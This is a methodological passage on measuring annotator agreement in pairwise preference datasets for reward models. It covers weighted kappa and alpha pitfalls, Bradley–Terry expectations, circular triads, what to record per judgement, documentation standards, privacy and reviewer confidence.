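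A sensible report treats ties as a third label when calculating the main agreement figure. It also gives each reviewer's tie rate and the agreement on pairs where both reviewers chose a side. Publishing the full three-by-three table of counts is better still, because readers can then apply any rule for handling ties.

### Preference strength

When labels have an order, an analyst can make large disagreements cost more than small ones. Weighted kappa does this for two reviewers:

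$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first reviewer labelled i and the second labelled j. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, which is the first reviewer's rate for i times the second's rate for j. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much the disagreement counts, and is 0 when the labels match. Linear weights use the distance between the labels, and quadratic weights use its square. The kappa of 0.55 in the table above uses linear weights, with left, tie and right scored as −1, 0 and 1.

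Ordinal alpha is Krippendorff's alpha with a distance that depends on how often people used the labels. For labels c and k, with c the lower, the squared distance is

$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of times all reviewers together used label g. Two labels are far apart if many of the recorded labels fall between them.

Both measures work poorly on the scale −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, which HelpSteer3-Preference uses. Changing a label from −1 to 1 reverses the winner, while changing it from 1 to 3 only strengthens the same preference. Both changes are two points by numerical value, so quadratic weights give each a penalty of 4. If distance is measured by position in the list, −1 and 1 are neighbours, so the reversal gets a penalty of 1 and the change in strength still gets 4. Neither set of penalties makes sense if the labels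 will be used to train a reward model on which answer won.

Software may use the labels' positions instead of their values without making this obvious. The *cohen_kappa_score* function in scikit-learn, a Python library, offers linear and quadratic weights. It calculates both by numbering the labels 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever their values are.

The effect can be large. For example, two teams of two reviewers might each label 100 pairs. Every reviewer uses −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and the two reviewers in each team give identical labels on 60 pairs. On each of the other 40 pairs, one reviewer in Team 1 gives −1 and the other gives 1. In Team 2, the two labels are either 1 and 3 or −1 and −3.

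| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 60% | 100% |
| Quadratic kappa by numerical value | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Quadratic kappa by position among the six labels | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Team 2's reviewers never disagree about which answer is better, yet the team scores far below Team 1 when agreement is measured by position. Ordinal alpha does not distinguish the teams, since it is also 0.84 for both.

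By default the function also leaves out labels that neither reviewer used. With −2 and 2 missing, it would number the remaining four labels 0 to 3, and both teams would score 0.84. Adding one −2 and one 2 would change the scores to about 0.94 and 0.75. Two languages could therefore get different scores merely because reviewers in one of them never used a label. Passing the function the list −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 fixes the spacing, because the unused 0 holds a place between −1 and 1. Even with this list, the function penalises the reversal no more than the change in strength.

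Reporting two figures is better. The first is chance-corrected agreement on direction, meaning which answer won. Team 1 has a kappa of 0.20 and Team 2 has a kappa of 1. The second is agreement on strength among the pairs where the reviewers chose the same winner. Team 1's reviewers agree on strength in all 60 of those pairs, and Team 2's reviewers agree in 60 of their 100.

Real data can hide reversals in the same way. Dsouza and Kovatchev scored direct choices from −2 to 2, with ties at 0, and found a quadratic kappa of 0.43. They called a pair ambiguous if its two labels differed by 3 or more. Removing those pairs raised kappa to 0.72, as removing the largest disagreements was almost certain to do. But slight preferences for opposite answers differ by only 2, so those pairs stayed in. After the filtering, the two students had still chosen opposite winners on 7% of pairs.

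### Expected agreement on close pairs

Careful reviewers will often reverse each other when two answers are about equally good. If each reviewer independently chooses A with probability p, both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². Their expected agreement is therefore

$$P = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1 + (2p-1)^2}{2}$$

The Bradley–Terry model connects p to a gap in quality. If d is candidate A's strength minus candidate B's, then p = σ(d), and 2p − 1 equals tanh(d/2), the hyperbolic tangent of half the gap. Taking 50% as the level of chance gives a corrected agreement of

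$$2P - 1 = \tanh^2(d/2)$$

For small gaps this is about d²/4, so halving the gap leaves only a quarter of the corrected agreement.

| Chance of choosing A (p) | Bradley–Terry gap (d) | Expected agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

At p = 0.6, reviewers agree only slightly more often than they would by guessing, although a large enough panel would reliably identify A as the favourite. Low agreement on such a pair is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are unreliable.

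The same reasoning applies to whole languages or tasks. In the earlier example, reviewers agreed 75% of the time in English and 60% in Korean. If all the pairs in a language had the same gap, these rates would imply gaps of about 1.76 in English and 0.96 in Korean. Equally careful reviewers would produce both rates if the Korean candidates were a little over half as far apart as the English ones. This could easily happen if the models being compared differed widely in quality in English but were all similarly mediocre in Korean.

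Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so a gap calculated from an overall agreement rate is only a rough guide. If p is 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.6 on the rest, agreement is 67%, whereas a uniform p of 0.75 would give 62.5%. The gap d can also include more than quality, such as the difference in length if every reviewer leans towards longer answers. Like a reward score, the expected agreement does not show whether reviewers are unsure or firmly divided.

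A tie option changes the calculation. Zhao and colleagues used an extension of Bradley–Terry by the statistician Roger Davidson, in which the probability of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

The parameter ν is larger when reviewers call ties more readily. Ties are most likely when d is 0, but allowing them does not necessarily improve agreement on equal candidates. If two reviewers each call a tie with probability t and otherwise pick a side at random, they give the same label with probability t² + (1 − t)²/2. When t is 20%, this probability is 0.36, compared with 0.50 under a forced choice. It rises above 0.50 only if reviewers call a tie more than two-thirds of the time.

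### Agreement and consistency with several candidates

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a coefficient of agreement, u, for cases where every reviewer judges every possible pair among several candidates. Let m be the number of reviewers, n the number of candidates, and $a_{ij}$ the number of reviewers who prefer candidate i to candidate j. Then

$$u = \frac{2\sum_{i \ne j}\binom{a_{ij}}{2}}{\binom{m}{2}\binom{n}{2}} - 1$$

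The sum is the number of times two reviewers made the same choice, and the denominator is the number of times they could have. So u is twice the raw agreement minus 1, the same as Bennett's S with two labels. The maximum of u is 1, but its minimum depends on the number of reviewers, because three people choosing between two answers cannot all disagree with each other. Documentation from the University of Tübingen gives the minimum as −1/(m − 1) when the number of reviewers, m, is even and −1/m when it is odd.

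Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* works through an example in which eight food critics compare five reasons for choosing a restaurant. Their u is about 0.24, so two critics agreed about 62% of the time. This agreement is modest but significantly different from chance (p = 0.0027).

The critics could give two factors half a point each if they thought them equally important, but this is a poor way to handle ties in u. If two critics both call a tie, each factor gets one point in total, the same as if the critics had chosen opposite sides, so the formula scores their agreement as complete disagreement. Projects with many ties should keep them as a separate label and use alpha.

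Kendall and Babington Smith also measured whether one person's choices are consistent with each other. If a reviewer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three choices. They called this a circular triad. An analyst can count the triads without listing them, using each candidate's number of wins, $s_i$:

$$c = \frac{n(n^2-1)}{24} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(s_i - \frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2$$

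Suppose a reviewer makes the three circular choices above and prefers all of A, B and C to a fourth candidate, D. The wins are 2, 2, 2 and 0. The first term is 2.5 and the second is 1.5, so there is one circular triad. If the reviewer had instead preferred D to C, the wins would be 2, 2, 1 and 1, and there would be two circular triads, the maximum for four candidates. The original triad would remain, and in the new one C beats A, A beats D and D beats C.

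The coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by its maximum. For n candidates, the maximum is (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even and (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd. The reviewer with one circular triad scores 0.5, and the one with two scores 0.

With only four candidates, ζ from a single prompt is weak evidence of a reviewer's consistency. Of the 64 possible sets of choices, 24 are perfectly consistent, so a reviewer who flipped a coin for each pair would get a perfect score of 1 more than a third of the time and would average 0.5. An analyst has to combine the counts from many prompts to assess a reviewer.

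Circular triads are also common when candidates are close, as *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) points out. Suppose three candidates are evenly spaced in quality and a reviewer picks the better of two adjacent candidates 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 22% of that reviewer's triads will be circular, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. If the reviewer picks the better one 90% of the time, only 2% will be circular. Zhao and colleagues found rates between 0.10% and 4.47% for their specialists, who compared paintings chosen to span good, medium and poor quality.

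Reviewers' agreement with each other can be high when their individual consistency is low, and vice versa. If five reviewers all make the same circular choices, u is 1 although none of them has a usable ranking. Suppose instead that one reviewer ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each is perfectly consistent, but u is −1/3, the lowest possible value for three reviewers. The majority vote is also circular, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A project that uses majority votes should therefore check for circles in those votes as well as in each reviewer's choices.

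Ties complicate this measure too, because a reviewer can be inconsistent without having circular preferences, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but calling A and C equal. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads among four candidates from two to four, so the original ζ no longer applies.

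Counting circular triads is a weak test of whether a dataset fits a model such as Bradley–Terry, which gives each candidate a single strength. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that Kendall and Babington Smith's test often missed a poor fit because it is based on three candidates at a time. The paper's own method, which uses all the comparisons together, did much better. Consistency within one round of judging also does not show that a second round would give the same order. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which studies rankings made by language models, therefore uses ζ together with Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings match.

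None of these checks works if reviewers rank all the candidates at once. A ranking cannot contain a circle, so the pairs taken from it always look consistent, even when the reviewer was guessing. Ranking is quicker, though, and k ranked answers yield k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

### Direct comparison and separate ratings

A project can also have reviewers rate each answer separately, then work out preferences from the ratings. Researchers have long argued that people compare two things more reliably than they score one at a time. Recent evidence mostly supports this, but the advantage varies widely and can be expensive to obtain.

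In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested three evaluation formats with professional translators. In one, translators marked the errors in a single translation, and the number and severity of the errors determined its score. In another, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the simplest, they said only which translation was better and whether it was much better. The same three people judged each passage in every format. Song and colleagues then reduced the results to "first better", "tie" or "second better" and calculated alpha.

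| Format | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Ties | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% in both | Baseline |
| Marking errors side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% and 12% | About 20% more |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% and 16% | About 60% less |

Only side-by-side error marking in English to German shows a large gain in alpha. Just choosing the better translation raised alpha by 0.02 or less, but it saved a lot of time and ranked the two systems in the same order as the other formats in nine of the ten system pairs tested.

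The tie rates suggest why separate scoring is noisier. In Chinese to English, translators who saw two translations separately marked a shared error the same way only 27% of the time, counting just the words they marked, compared with 68% when they saw the translations side by side. Marking a shared error in only one translation creates a preference that nobody holds. However, the translators did the separate marking in 2023 and the side-by-side marking in 2024, so practice or other changes over that year may account for part of the difference.

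Zhao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for comparisons. Five specialists rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, rested for two days, and then compared pairs of the same paintings. The researchers turned each person's judgements into a ranking and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. These values look high partly because unrelated rankings from five people give an average W of 0.2, not 0. The average correlation between two specialists' rankings was 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

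Each ranking from comparisons used 612 judgements, while each ranking from ratings used only 50. A fairer test converts each specialist's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings, so comparisons kept an advantage, though a smaller one. The specialists always did the ratings first, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped them in the comparisons.

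The comparisons took about 108 hours of the specialists' time, and the ratings about 7. A project could use some of the time saved to collect ratings from more specialists. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows as more people's scores are averaged, ratings from nine specialists would be about as reliable as comparisons from five. Those ratings would take roughly 13 hours. This assumes that the extra specialists are as good as the first five, but ratings would still take less time even if that assumption were off by a fair amount.

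Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage for either direct choices or choices inferred from ratings. With ties scored midway between the two answers, weighted kappa was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for inferred ones. Their instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the students may have disagreed mainly about what to value, and changing the format would not fix that.

Ratings and direct choices are not interchangeable, even when the same person gives both. In the same experiment, a student's direct choice matched the choice implied by that student's own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two students' direct choices matched each other. Some of the mismatches are pairs that the student tied in one format but not the other, and others may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, a project that changes format halfway through should not treat the two halves as one dataset.

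High agreement on ratings does not establish high agreement on preferences either. *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) introduced an Indonesian dataset of 4,099 preference pairs and reported alphas of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. Both figures are for 5-point ratings of individual answers by two groups of reviewers. The researchers converted the annotations into pairs afterwards and did not report agreement on the preferences.

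Agreement on ratings can be very different from agreement on preferences. Suppose two reviewers rate two answers to each of 100 prompts. On half the prompts both answers are good, and one reviewer rates them 5 and 4 while the other rates them 4 and 5. On the rest both answers are bad, and the first reviewer rates them 2 and 1 while the second rates them 1 and 2. Alpha, using squared differences between ratings, is 0.80 because the reviewers agree about which prompts got good answers, but they prefer opposite answers on every prompt. Conversely, if one reviewer rates every answer one point lower than a colleague does, alpha falls even though their preferences are the same.

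The Indonesian reviewers probably did agree about relevance, since an alpha of 0.965 means their relevance ratings differed little. But when two answers are equally relevant, the preference must depend on fluency or on the reviewers' overall favourite, and agreement on the favourite could be much lower. To check, an analyst can convert each reviewer's annotations into choices before combining them, as Zhao and colleagues did, and then calculate agreement on those choices, keeping ties as a separate label.

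## What to record for each judgement

To calculate an agreement coefficient, a project needs only three facts about each judgement: which pair it concerned, who made it and which label they gave. Those facts can show that reviewers agree less often in Korean than in English, but not why. Finding the cause takes a fuller record, and the project has to save most of it when each judgement is made, because reviewers won't remember months later which web page they had open or which answer was on the left.

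Two linked tables are enough. The first has a row for each pair and holds the material shared by everyone who reviews that pair. The second has a row for each judgement. If a reviewer judges a pair again or changes a label after a discussion, the project adds a row to the second table and keeps the old row unchanged.

| What to record | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full conversation and the turn under judgement | Find ambiguous prompts |
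| Original language, translator and native check | Compare agreement on original and translated prompts |
| Both candidates as displayed, with models and settings | Calculate kappa by model and see which models are closely matched |
| Screen order | Test for position bias |
| Rubric version and language | Compare agreement before and after a change of wording |
| Reviewer's pseudonym and vendor | Measure self-consistency and trace a cluster to one person or team |
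| Reviewer's languages and expertise | Check whether disagreement follows either of them |
| Time taken | Look for rushed judgements |
| Label, strength, reason and confidence | Separate firm reversals from close calls |
| Sources available, opened and relied on | Find disagreements that come from different evidence |
| Every adjudication step | Keep independent labels apart from later ones |

### The prompt and the candidates

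The stored conversation should be the one that reviewers saw. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues replaced the chatbot's earlier turns with new ones from their own set of models, and reviewers saw only the replacements. The researchers checked about a hundred of these conversations and found few that read unnaturally. In those, the user's follow-up may refer to something missing from the new turn. An analyst who had only the original conversation could mistake the resulting disagreement for carelessness.

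A single language field is not enough, because a Korean prompt may have been translated from English. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found that some text its publishers called native-authored had been machine-translated from English. They record authorship and native review separately, since a native speaker may have carefully edited a translated text, and nobody may have independently checked a native-authored one.

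The record needs each candidate's settings as well as its model's name, so that results from different settings of the same model can be separated. In the Search Arena votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected, sonar-pro had an average win rate of 63.9% when set to use a large amount of search material and 57.6% on the medium setting.

The displayed answer can also differ from the one the model wrote. On SciArena, a site where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, a second language model tidies each answer's formatting before anyone sees it (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The site switched that model from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 on 20 April 2025. Search Arena randomly showed citations in either a common style or the provider's own. Miroyan and colleagues knew which style each voter saw, so they could check whether it affected votes, and they found no significant effect.

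The judgement table should include the order in which the answers appeared on screen, because two reviewers may see the same pair in opposite orders. Both can then click "left" and choose different answers, so labels coded by screen side don't measure agreement. The analyst can instead randomly assign the letters A and B to the answers in each pair, keep them the same for all reviewers, and code each choice by letter.

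### The reviewer and the judgement

Each judgement's record should include the rubric version, because projects often change their instructions partway through. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with quoted sources. Reviewers had a long form to fill in before giving an overall preference, but for most of the project they had to complete all of it for only 10% of comparisons. Towards the end, the researchers made the coherence rating compulsory for every comparison, so a missing rating is an error only in judgements made after that change.

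A reviewer's pseudonym, a code that always stands for the same person, matters most when a few people do much of the work. For WebGPT, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data. The vendor that employed the reviewer matters too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor handled the multilingual part and another handled everything else. Multilingual labels clustered near zero, while the other labels mostly favoured one answer clearly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Recording the vendor can't show which explanation is right, because vendor and language changed together, but it lets the analyst see the problem. The project could then ask each vendor to relabel some of the other's pairs.

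Expertise depends on the question, so a general field such as "has a degree" is weak evidence that a reviewer can judge a particular answer. When three of SciArena's researchers checked 150 votes from the public, they could not assess 17 of them because they did not know the subject. On a form without an "I cannot judge this" option, they would have had to guess or record a tie.

Collecting age, sex and similar attributes is harder to justify. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens gathered 45,000 judgements from 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race, and found that background played a significant role. Their tasks included rating offensiveness and politeness, which one would expect background to affect. There is less reason to collect these attributes when annotators are comparing answers about spreadsheet formulas.

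The time taken for each judgement is useful only with a threshold that suits the task. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites and keeps only votes from users who spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites. WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes on average, so a ten-minute limit would have removed many careful judgements. A quick vote may also mean that the winner was obvious, so dropping quick votes could make reviewers appear to disagree more than they did.

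The label should distinguish a tie from a verdict that both answers are bad, because the second gives more information. SciArena's 20,832 votes include 1,746 ties and 587 "both bad" verdicts. Written explanations help because two people can give the same label for different reasons. Wang and colleagues' reviewers wrote theirs in English, even for Korean or Chinese answers, so a vague explanation may reflect the reviewer's English. Confidence is worth recording if reviewers state it before they see anyone else's label.

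For each adjudication step, the record should identify the adjudicator by pseudonym and list the labels, reasons and sources that person had seen. Otherwise an analyst may count a label that followed a discussion as an independent judgement.

### Source evidence

A reviewer who checks an answer judges it partly by whatever they happen to read. For questions that depend on sources, a project should therefore save:

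- the searches each candidate ran and the documents it received
- the sources each reviewer opened
- the passage each reviewer relied on, and its language
- the date on which each person saw it

A saved copy of the passage is better than a link, because web pages change.

WebGPT limited the problem by supplying the evidence, so reviewers did not have to do their own research. They saw each answer with the extracts that the model had quoted, rated how far to trust the sources, and marked how well they supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Two reviewers of a pair saw the same extracts, but they could still disagree about what was common knowledge, and a misleading quotation could mislead them both.

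Nakano and colleagues released 19,578 of these comparisons. Each contains the question, the extracts the model quoted with their page titles and domains, both answers, and a score for how strongly the reviewer preferred one. The release does not identify the reviewer or the model that wrote each answer. It also omits the reviewer's ratings of each claim, so an analyst cannot tell which claim made an answer lose.

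The two 2025 datasets include more detail about the candidates. Search Arena's data include the web addresses each model retrieved and a log of its steps. SciArena runs one search per question and gives both models the same 30 passages, so the winner must have used them better. On Search Arena, the winner may have found better pages.

Storing the citations lets analysts test whether bad ones are associated with more votes, as irrelevant ones were on Search Arena. On SciArena, supporting citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.155) and irrelevant or contradictory ones with fewer (−0.154). SciArena's voters were mostly trained researchers, who may check sources more often. However, the figures are not strictly comparable, because only SciArena combined irrelevant and contradictory citations into one category.

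Search Arena's public data do not include which links a voter opened, so nobody can tell whether voters who rewarded irrelevant citations read them and didn't mind, or never opened them. This matters to rubric designers because only voters who never opened the links need an instruction to do so.

### A complete record

Suppose a user asks in Korean whether a city museum is open on Mondays. The museum began closing on Mondays on 1 March 2026 and updated its Korean page, but its English page still says that it opens every day. A project could store the pair like this:

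| Field | Pair KO-0412 |
|---|---|
| Conversation | One turn: "Is the city museum open on Mondays?" (in Korean) |
| Origin | Written in Korean by a user, 3 March 2026; not translated |
| Task | Factual question with sources |
| Candidate A | "No, it is closed on Mondays" (in Korean), citing the museum's Korean page |
| A's model and settings | Model M1, February 2026 version, temperature 0.7, web search on |
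| A's evidence | One search in Korean; saved copy of the Korean page, 3 March |
| Candidate B | "Yes, it opens every day" (in Korean), citing the museum's English page |
| B's model and settings | Model M2, January 2026 version, temperature 0.7, web search on |
| B's evidence | One search in English; saved copy of the English page, 3 March |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The three judgements are separate rows in the project's database, shown here as columns:

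| Field | Reviewer R07 | Reviewer R12 | Adjudicator J02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | V1 | V1 | V2 |
| Languages | Native Korean | Native English, fluent Korean | Native Korean, fluent English |
| Expertise | None in this subject | None in this subject | Professional fact-checker |
| Rubric | Version 2.1, Korean | Version 2.1, English | Version 2.1, Korean |
| Answer on the left | A | B | A |
| Date and time taken | 5 March, 3 min 10 s | 6 March, 2 min 40 s | 9 March, 11 min |
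| Earlier labels seen | None | None | Both, with reasons and sources |
| Pages opened | Korean page | English page | Both pages |
| Passage relied on | "Closed on Mondays from 1 March" (in Korean) | "Open daily" (in English) | The Korean notice, which is newer |
| Label and strength | A, much better | B, much better | A, much better |
| Reason | B would send the user to a closed museum | A contradicts the museum's website | The English page is out of date |
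| Confidence | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Status | Independent | Independent | Final; both earlier labels kept |

Each reviewer chose correctly according to the page they had read, and the evidence fields suggest that the museum's outdated page caused the disagreement. With only the labels, the project might conclude that R12, whose first language is English, judges Korean answers poorly, and might retrain a reviewer who had not been careless. To check the cause, the project could show both reviewers both pages and save their new labels as extra rows. If R12 switches to A, the different evidence was probably the cause, but if R12 still prefers B, the two reviewers may understand the rubric differently.

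A rubric also needs a rule about dates. WebGPT's researchers told a separate group of reviewers, in shorter instructions, to check claims with a search engine and accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the last ten years. Both museum answers are correct under that rule. Wang and colleagues instead had reviewers mark down answers that were out of date as of July 2024, unless the answer stated that limitation. Teams using these two rules could disagree about the museum even after reading the same pages.

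### A record with only "chosen" and "rejected"

Many preference datasets would reduce all of this to three fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Is the city museum open on Mondays? |
| Chosen | No, it is closed on Mondays |
| Rejected | Yes, it opens every day |

This is enough to train a reward model, and it even contains the correct answer. But nobody could calculate an agreement coefficient from a file of such rows, and the row leaves these questions open:

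- How many people judged the pair, and did any of them prefer the other answer?
- Did the same reviewer also disagree with colleagues on other pairs?
- Was the preference slight or strong, and how confident was each reviewer?
- Which models wrote the answers, and with what settings?
- Which answer was on the left?
- Did someone translate the prompt or the rubric?
- Which rubric did the reviewers follow, and did it have a rule about dates?
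- Did the reviewers speak the language and know the subject?
- What did each reviewer read, in which language and on what date?
- Did an adjudicator choose the winner, and after seeing what?

Even a carefully collected dataset can lose the record of how reviewers split. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts judged each pair independently, and the researchers rotated them to reduce the influence of any one person. The resulting dataset uses the majority vote and contains only the query, the preferred report and the rejected report. With three experts, a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote therefore produce the same row. If 60% of experts would prefer one of two reports, three of them will split 2–1 on that pair 72% of the time.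 The missing information could therefore matter for a large share of close pairs, and keeping the individual votes would have taken almost no extra work.

### Documentation standards

Dataset documentation has improved, but most of it describes a dataset as a whole. The best-known templates are *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and *Data Statements for NLP*, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman. According to Onuoha and colleagues, both recommend judging a dataset's fitness for a purpose by structured questions about its origin, annotation and intended use. *Data Statements for NLP* also covers language varieties and annotators' backgrounds, which suits multilingual preference data.

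A reader could learn from either document that a project used two rubric versions and 40 reviewers, but normally not which version applied to a particular label. The reader therefore could not test whether the change of rubric affected agreement. Onuoha and colleagues get closer to this level of detail by filling in a 31-field form for each language in a dataset, but each form still covers thousands of judgements.

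*Croissant* (2024) describes these templates as mainly for human readers and proposes a format that software can read too. The format adds a layer of description on top of a dataset's existing files. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) extended it with Croissant-RAI, a vocabulary for responsible-AI documentation. The current version of Croissant is 1.1, which the industry consortium MLCommons published in January 2026 as the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). MLCommons (2026) lists the additions in this version as machine-readable provenance, links to specialist vocabularies, and usage policies that software can enforce.

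MLCommons also lists Croissant's fields for the annotation protocol and platform as properties of the whole dataset, and each holds free text. Croissant can describe the tables inside a dataset without dictating how they store their data, so a project can keep its own judgement table and use Croissant to document the columns, but it would have to choose those columns itself. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a tool for people submitting datasets to the machine-learning conference, checks whether responsible-AI fields are present. A dataset of "chosen" and "rejected" pairs could have all of those fields and still be useless for studying disagreement.

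### The privacy cost of releasing individual labels

The fields that best explain disagreement are also the most likely to identify people. A pseudonym hides a person's name but connects everything they did. Each voter in the Search Arena data has a fixed code, and such a code can link one person's question about an inherited illness to their question about religion. For paid reviewers, the code links labels on political or moral questions, working hours, written reasons and, if the project stores them, the web pages they opened. An employer who recognised someone in the data could also see how often that person disagreed with colleagues.

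Reviewers in small groups are easier to identify. Wang and colleagues published their reviewers' countries only as percentages for each part of the dataset. Lithuania accounts for 0.1% of the multilingual reviewers, which is at most about ten people even if all of the roughly 6,400 reviewers worked on that part. If the release had attached a country, native language and profession to each label, a colleague might have quickly identified them. Multilingual projects have this problem more often because some of their languages will have only a few reviewers.

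Automatic filters help with the text but not with this kind of identification. Miroyan and colleagues used Google software to remove details such as email addresses and card numbers, and it flagged about 2% of examples. Such a filter can miss a user who describes an unusual job in a small town. People can ask to have their Search Arena records removed, but copies already downloaded will remain.

Consent should match what the project will publish. Search Arena told users in its terms that it might distribute their conversations under an open licence. Wang and colleagues' vendors obtained reviewers' consent to use their data to train models, but a reviewer could reasonably agree to that and still object to a public list of their own labels. Croissant's new usage policies can attach such conditions to a dataset, but they only work if people and software follow them.

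A project can publish useful agreement data without reviewer codes, because Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha depend only on how many people gave each label to each pair. A table of those counts, with each pair's language, task and rubric version, would let outsiders recalculate both coefficients and resample prompts for confidence intervals. However, they could not measure reviewers' self-consistency, identify an unusual reviewer or estimate how the result would change with a different team.

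For those analyses, a project could give researchers access to coded labels under an agreement that forbids attempts to identify anyone. It could also give each reviewer a new code for each language or task, to limit how much of one person's work anyone could link together. Reviewer attributes should be as broad as the analysis allows, such as "native speaker" instead of a home region. The written reasons and the logs of opened pages need the most caution, and in many projects they should probably stay inside the organisation that collected them.

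## Reviewer confidence and the stability of a judgement

The museum record has separate fields for preference strength and confidence. Many annotation forms have only one scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", so a reviewer who is unsure may choose "slightly better" to show it. Few forms include a question about whether the reviewer is competent to judge the pair.

### Strength, confidence and competence

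Preference strength is how much better the reviewer finds one answer than the other. Confidence is how sure the reviewer is of that verdict. Competence is whether the reviewer knows enough to judge the pair, or can check what they need to.

A reviewer comparing two thank-you emails may be certain that they are almost equally good. Another reviewer, comparing opposite answers about whether two medicines are safe to combine, may know that one answer must be much worse but be unable to check which.

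| | Thank-you emails | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A slightly better | A much better |
| Confidence | 95% sure that they are close | 55% sure that it is A |
| Competent to judge? | Yes | No |

On a scale from "definitely A" to "definitely B", both reviewers would probably choose a point near the middle, and the project team could not tell the firm verdict on the emails from the guess about medicines. On a scale that measured only strength of preference, the guess would count for more than the careful verdict. The project should keep the verdict on the emails and send the medicines pair to a pharmacist.

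Reviewers' confidence also does not always match their competence. A pharmacist may be unsure because the evidence is mixed, and a layperson may be sure and wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" and "cannot judge" options, without penalising reviewers who use them. Offering both is better than merging them, because only "cannot judge" is a reason to find another reviewer.

Even when confidence and strength of preference have separate fields, reviewers may not answer them independently. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) had people classify sentences as neutral or emotional and rate their own confidence. Confidence was related to disagreement between raters, but it also rose with the intensity of the emotion. Reviewers may likewise feel more confident simply because the difference between the options looks large. An analyst can check whether the confidence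 field adds information by comparing confident and unsure labels of the same strength.

### Testing whether confidence is informative

The basic test is to group the labels by stated confidence, then calculate agreement and self-consistency in each group. If "very sure" labels match other reviewers' labels no more often than "unsure" ones do, filling in the confidence field is a waste of the reviewers' time.

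Agreement involves two people, who may differ in confidence. *Decomposing Generalization* (2019), a study of how people classify general and particular statements, multiplied the two annotators' confidence scores, which gives a high value only if both were sure. In a regression that allowed for differences between annotators and between items, the likelihood of agreement rose with this product.

*MentalManip* (2024), a dataset of manipulative conversations, seems to contradict this. Across its 17 annotators, the correlation between average confidence and average agreement was −0.21 (p = 0.41). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.3. The result also compares more confident people with less confident ones, so it doesn't show whether people agree more on the items they feel sure about. A better test would compare agreement on each reviewer's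 confident labels with agreement on the same reviewer's unsure ones.

If reviewers state confidence as a percentage, an analyst can also plot calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of labels that are right. The analyst needs to define "right" for preferences, and the wording of the question should match that definition. Suppose 70% of all reviewers would choose A, and one reviewer is 90% sure that most people prefer A. That reviewer looks overconfident if the analyst checks against one colleague, who would choose A only 70% of the time, but well calibrated if the analyst checks against the majority of nine colleagues, which would favour A about 90% of the time.

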